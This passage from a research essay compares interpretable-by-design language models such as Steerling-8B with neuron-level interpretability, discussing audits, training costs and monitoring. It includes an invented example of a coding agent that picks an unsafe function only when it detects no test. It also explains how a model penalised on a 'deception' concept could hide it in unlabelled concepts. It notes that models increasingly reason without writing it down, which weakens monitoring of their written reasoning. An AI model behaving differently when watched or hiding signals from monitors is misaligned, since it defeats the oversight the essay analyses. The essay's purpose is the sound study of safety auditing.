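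Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method for closing this gap. The provider commits to a particular model and then proves that this model produced each response. Anthropic has released a prototype called FlashProve. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. This is too much for everyday use, but an auditor could ask for proofs for a small random sample of responses.

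In principle, such a proof could also cover an explanation. Steerling-8B computes the contribution of "sports" to a token's score as part of producing its answer, so a developer could prove that it had reported that number honestly. A developer could do the same for a neuron's activation in an ordinary network. But the proof would not show that "sports" is the right name for the variable, so someone would still have to test the labels.

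### What a bottleneck before the output leaves out

In an invented example, a coding agent with a concept module like Steerling-8B's has to choose between two functions for copying text, one of which is unsafe because it doesn't check the length. An earlier layer has computed whether the agent seems to be under test, and the final vector h depends on the result. The stored vectors are (1, 0.5) for the unsafe function and (1, −0.5) for the safe one.

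| Situation | h | Score of unsafe function | Score of safe function |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of a test | (2, 1) | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Signs of a test | (2, −1) | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |

The first number in each sum comes from a known concept, "C programming", and the second from an unlabelled one. "C programming" adds 2 to both functions' scores, so the unlabelled concept alone determines the choice. This is true even though the split is exact, the label is correct, and the known concept supplies 80% of the winning score. An auditor would learn more by breaking down the difference between the two scores by concept, since "C programming" contributes nothing to it.

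Even then, the auditor would not learn why the agent made the choice. An accurate name for the unlabelled concept would be something like "unsafe copying", but the agent's check for signs of a test took place in the backbone, which the module does not explain.

Information can also travel between tokens without passing through the module. Steerling-8B's attention blocks are all in the backbone, and they read the backbone's vectors for earlier tokens directly. A plan the model forms while processing its instructions could therefore affect a word thousands of tokens later. The module would show some effect on that word's score, but not where the effect came from.

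Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that inherent interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency" and that they don't claim people can understand the whole model. Their description is more accurate than Guide Labs' marketing. Julius Adebayo, who runs the company and supervised the paper, calls Steerling-8B "fully transparent by design" in his essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, updated March 2026).

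A designer could put a bottleneck after every layer instead. ParityTransformer comes close, with a bottleneck before each MLP block, but its entries have no names and it needs many times the training compute of a dense model. Naming the entries in advance would be difficult because, although annotators can recognise that a passage is about sports, they have no list of the intermediate steps a network uses to detect whether someone is testing it.

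### Guide Labs' audit demonstration

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a procedure for auditing Steerling-8B and then correcting it. To audit the model, staff identify the concepts behind a harmful output and search the 11 billion labelled training passages for the most similar ones. For example, when the model produced instructions for making smoke bombs, they found similar guides in the training data.

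Guide Labs says these passages "shaped" the output, but the published examples better fit Madsen and colleagues' weaker claim of similarity. For a generated sentence about proving that the square root of 2 is irrational, one retrieved passage explains how to disprove a statement with a counterexample. The subject is related, but nothing shows that the model learned the proof from that passage. The search might still help an auditor find dangerous material in the training data.

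In the correction stage, staff can either suppress the concepts that were active in the harmful output or copy in the pattern of concept activations for a refusal, such as "I cannot help with that". Guide Labs tested this on harmful prompts from the WildGuard dataset. The share of prompts that produced harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than Guide Labs got by finetuning a LLaMA model of similar size on 10,000 corrective examples.

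The comparison is hard to interpret because it involves two different networks. It would be fairer to finetune Steerling-8B itself on the same examples. Guide Labs also doesn't report how often the corrected model refuses harmless prompts, and the 29% means little without that rate. An engineer could bring the rate of harmful answers close to zero by copying the refusal pattern into every response, but the model would then refuse everything. A person or another system also has to decide which prompts need the correction.

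The larger problem is that the demonstration starts from visibly harmful outputs, while an auditor mostly wants to find behaviour that hasn't shown up yet. To test whether the concept module helps with that, one team could train a hidden behaviour into Steerling-8B and ask other people to find it, some with access to the module and some without. Guide Labs has not published such a test, and it says it has "only begun to stress-test" the method's reliability.

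### Reinforcement learning, long reasoning and agents

Developers usually follow instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Steerling-8B's training stopped before this stage, and the CRATE language models and OpenAI's sparse transformers were trained only to predict text or code. So there is no direct evidence on whether intended semantics survive reinforcement learning in any of these designs.

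Reinforcement learning may well change what a model's variables mean, because the reward depends only on whether the model completed the task. Developers could try to prevent this by keeping the concept loss on and having the labelling network annotate the text that the model writes. But Madsen and colleagues kept their interpretability losses on during instruction tuning, which changes a model much less than reinforcement learning does, and the known and unknown concepts still became more entangled.

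The labels also suit agents poorly. Madsen and colleagues labelled passages of about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code, and nearly all the labels are topics. An agent that repairs a failing test and one that deletes it could both be labelled "software testing". A plan that unfolds over thousands of tokens has no label. Madsen and colleagues say the fixed library is a first version and expect later ones to be hierarchical and adaptive.

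Another proposal is to write rewards in terms of concepts, so that training can influence which concepts a model uses to decide. This would be risky. Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever its "deception" concept is active. The model can avoid the penalty by not deceiving anyone, or by moving the same information into one of its 101,000 unlabelled concepts or the residual. Both reduce the penalty equally, so the developer would need a measurement of deception that wasn't used in training to tell them apart.

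Listing the concepts behind each token becomes impractical when a model reasons at length. Steerling-8B uses at most 160 concepts per token, which a person can read. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would produce up to 1.6 million contributions, and someone would need another tool to summarize them. In their survey of interpretable language models, Yutong Gao and colleagues describe a similar problem with post-hoc methods that intervene on single components, whose explanations are so detailed that they are hard to combine into an account of what the model is doing.

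An auditor could read a model's written reasoning, but models can increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI likewise found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it more important to look inside models. However, in a model built like Steerling-8B, unwritten reasoning would happen in the backbone, which the concept module doesn't explain.

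Madsen and colleagues hope that people will eventually monitor an agent's concepts and correct them while it works. Steerling-8B is too weak to test this idea properly. After mid-training, it solved 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

### How far away is the frontier?

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token. For Steerling-8B this gives 6 × 8 billion × 1.35 trillion, or about 6.5 × 10²² operations. The rule leaves out some of the operations in attention, so the true figure is probably between 7 and 8 × 10²².

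Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train their leading models, but the largest current runs probably exceed 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies. That threshold is 1,300 to 1,500 times the compute used to train Steerling-8B. The open models that Madsen and colleagues used for comparison are also far below it. The most heavily trained one used about 10²⁴ operations, 16 times as many as Steerling-8B.

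Madsen and colleagues think their scaling laws show that a frontier-grade interpretable model is feasible. Their experiments span three orders of magnitude of compute, and a frontier run would require extrapolating at least three more beyond Steerling-8B. They might be right about the loss, since the concept module would be a small part of such a large network. I am less confident that the variables would keep their meanings, because concepts became entangled only in the full-sized run.

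The gap is larger for sparse weights. If a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a comparable dense one, matching a dense model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ operations. That ratio comes from tiny models and could change with model size or better hardware, but it would have to fall substantially before anyone could consider such a run.

### Who would pay for a performance gap?

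A small difference in loss can take much more compute to close. In Madsen and colleagues' fit for ordinary left-to-right models, loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.060. A design whose loss is r times an ordinary model's at the same compute, and falls at the same rate, needs r^(1/0.060) times as much compute to match the ordinary model's loss.

| Extra loss | Compute needed to match the ordinary model |
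|---|---|
| 1% | 1.18 times |
| 3% | 1.64 times |
| 10% | 4.9 times |

On a training run that costs $1 billion, a 1% gap in loss would therefore add about $180 million to the cost. CRATE-α Base had a loss 10% higher than GPT-2's, although its training was unfinished. A laboratory that accepted a gap of that size would fall behind any rival that didn't, unless its customers valued the explanations enough to make up for it.

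Some customers, such as a bank that has to justify refusing a loan, might prefer a somewhat weaker model with dependable explanations. Guide Labs also argues that its design saves money because engineers can suppress a concept immediately instead of collecting examples and retraining. If the demonstration on harmful prompts held up in a fairer comparison, this saving could offset part of the gap, especially for companies that often need to correct a model's behaviour.

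A government could also require every developer to use interpretable designs, which would remove the competitive disadvantage of using them within its borders. But the law would need a measurable definition of interpretability, and developers could easily satisfy the existing measures without making their models easier to understand. If the law required concepts to account for 85% of each prediction, Steerling-8B would meet that threshold on average, but so would a model that got the whole 85% from unnamed concepts.

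Converting an existing model would be cheaper than training a new one. Yutong Gao and colleagues describe B-cos language models, which are made by replacing a pretrained network's linear operations with ones that encourage the weights to align with the relevant input, then finetuning the network. Madsen and colleagues expect finetuning to give weaker guarantees than pretraining, because it rearranges existing representations rather than shaping them from the start. A developer might still accept weaker guarantees to avoid repeating the most expensive part of training.

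### Are ordinary networks readable enough already?

The case for accepting any drawbacks of interpretable designs depends on how well researchers can explain ordinary models. Several findings from late 2026 suggest they can do this better than most people had assumed.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained, but warns that the exact figures depend on how strictly one defines a single job. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things began by detecting one thing and expanded from there. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

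In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, on each pass. The loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. The comparison passages were random text, though, and most random text is easy to rule out. Passages that are on the same subject but don't activate the neuron would be harder to rule out.

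In a stricter test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activity on each token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. Putting the simulated values into the network recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored after switching the neuron off. Few concept labels in networks that are interpretable by construction have passed a comparable causal test.

Shone and Dunlap found that it helps to look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. The connection is that the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, but the automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention John. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact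 wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact.

The main objection is again about quantity. inneratom-ai found that the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 active neurons per token to keep its loss nearly unchanged, and the largest needs about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. In Tigges and colleagues' model, counting an always-on expert raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to 18%. Steerling-8B's list of 160 concepts is far shorter, but it describes only the last step, while the 286,000 neurons are spread through every layer.

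The results also may not apply to the most important models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the frontier labs knows whether the methods work on the labs' unpublished architectures, though at least some of the work probably transfers.

### What each side can answer

Adebayo compares post-hoc interpretability to reading tea leaves. In one experiment, researchers randomized the last layer of an image network and applied fifteen methods meant to highlight the parts of an image a prediction depends on. The methods still produced plausible pictures. An auditor can't rely on an explanation that looks equally convincing for a working model and a broken one.

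This is a good argument against judging explanations by how plausible they look, but it is weaker against the neuron studies. Their descriptions predict when neurons will be active, and the researchers tested the descriptions by switching neurons off. Neurons are also parts of the model itself, whereas a sparse autoencoder is a second network whose entries might come out differently with another random seed.

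Guide Labs still has two good replies. The network never learned to work with a neuron missing, so its response to losing one may not reflect that neuron's normal role. Each new training run also produces new neurons that researchers have to describe, while Steerling-8B's list of concepts stays the same. A fixed list would make it much easier to compare versions of a model, provided the labels are true in every version.

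The designers of the other architectures have narrower or different goals. Yu and colleagues use "interpretable" to mean that the mathematical role of each layer in CRATE is known, which would help someone designing networks more than someone investigating a suspicious output. OpenAI researchers propose using weight-sparse transformers to explain narrow parts of a dense model's behaviour. An auditor could combine these explanations with descriptions of neurons in the rest of the network.

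Cammarata's work also gives some support to the idea that design matters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret. After architectural improvements that engineers had introduced for other reasons, between 99 and 100% were easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. None of these changes assigned a meaning to any neuron in advance, so a developer might get much of the benefit by choosing the most readable of several ordinary designs that perform equally well. Researchers would need to show that this works for large language models, but asking a laboratory to do this would be far easier than asking it to accept a higher loss.

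### How laboratories use interpretability now

The largest laboratories have been moving away from the goal of explaining a whole network. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems directly. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. According to Lindsey, its work now includes finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, such as attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

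These investigations often try to determine what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Such findings are also relevant to release decisions. The system card Anthropic released with its 5.2 models reports how well they solve problems without written reasoning. That result suggests that monitoring the text alone may miss something, but it doesn't establish that the models are safe.

Auditors can already search ordinary open models for behaviours that someone deliberately trained in, such as backdoors. Shone and Dunlap did this by comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning. They found that finetuning mostly reused functions the neurons had learned in pretraining, so an auditor could keep many of the old descriptions of them. This may not hold after extensive reinforcement learning, which changes a model more than finetuning does.

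They also examined models from which developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor could use this finding directly, because a developer might cite such a method as evidence that a model is safe to release. Guide Labs has not shown that its concept module can support a similar finding.

### Where the designs could help sooner

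Some uses don't require an interpretable model to compete with a frontier system. The most established is narrow, high-stakes prediction from structured data, where Rudin argues that simple models do as well as complex ones. In the interview with Scallan, Rudin recalls first trying a black-box model on New York's power grid and getting recommendations that made no sense. Algorithms from Rudin's group already help predict seizures. A hospital that needs only one kind of prediction has little reason to use a general language model for it.

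Interpretable networks could also serve as monitors. A developer might use a smaller concept bottleneck model to check an opaque agent's actions and raise an alarm, listing the concepts that triggered it. A person could then review those concepts before stopping the agent. A performance gap would matter less here, because the monitor only has to classify its inputs. But a monitor limited to the agent's text would miss anything the agent didn't write down, and one that reads the agent's internal vectors would face the same labelling problems as any other concept model.

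Such a monitor may not be the best choice. Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons in ordinary models to detect harmful text, without extra training. The neurons usually did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. A concept-based monitor would need to detect harmful text nearly as well as those classifiers, or give explanations useful enough to justify missing more cases.

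Finally, built-in designs could help researchers test post-hoc tools. With an ordinary network, nobody knows the right explanation, so it is difficult to tell whether a tool has found it. With a strict bottleneck that uses hard yes/no concepts, at least part of the explanation is known, because the designer knows which variables the prediction passed through. Researchers could hide those variables, apply a sparse autoencoder or a neuron-describing agent to the network, and count how many the tool recovers.

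Steerling-8B would allow a larger version of the same test, using its 33,732 known concept vectors. Its labels are an imperfect standard for checking results, since some variables may carry information that their labels don't cover, so researchers would first have to measure this leakage. Circuits from weight-sparse transformers are also an imperfect standard, because Drori's experiments showed that pruning can produce a small circuit that the full model doesn't use. If a post-hoc tool disagreed with such a circuit, the tool might be right.
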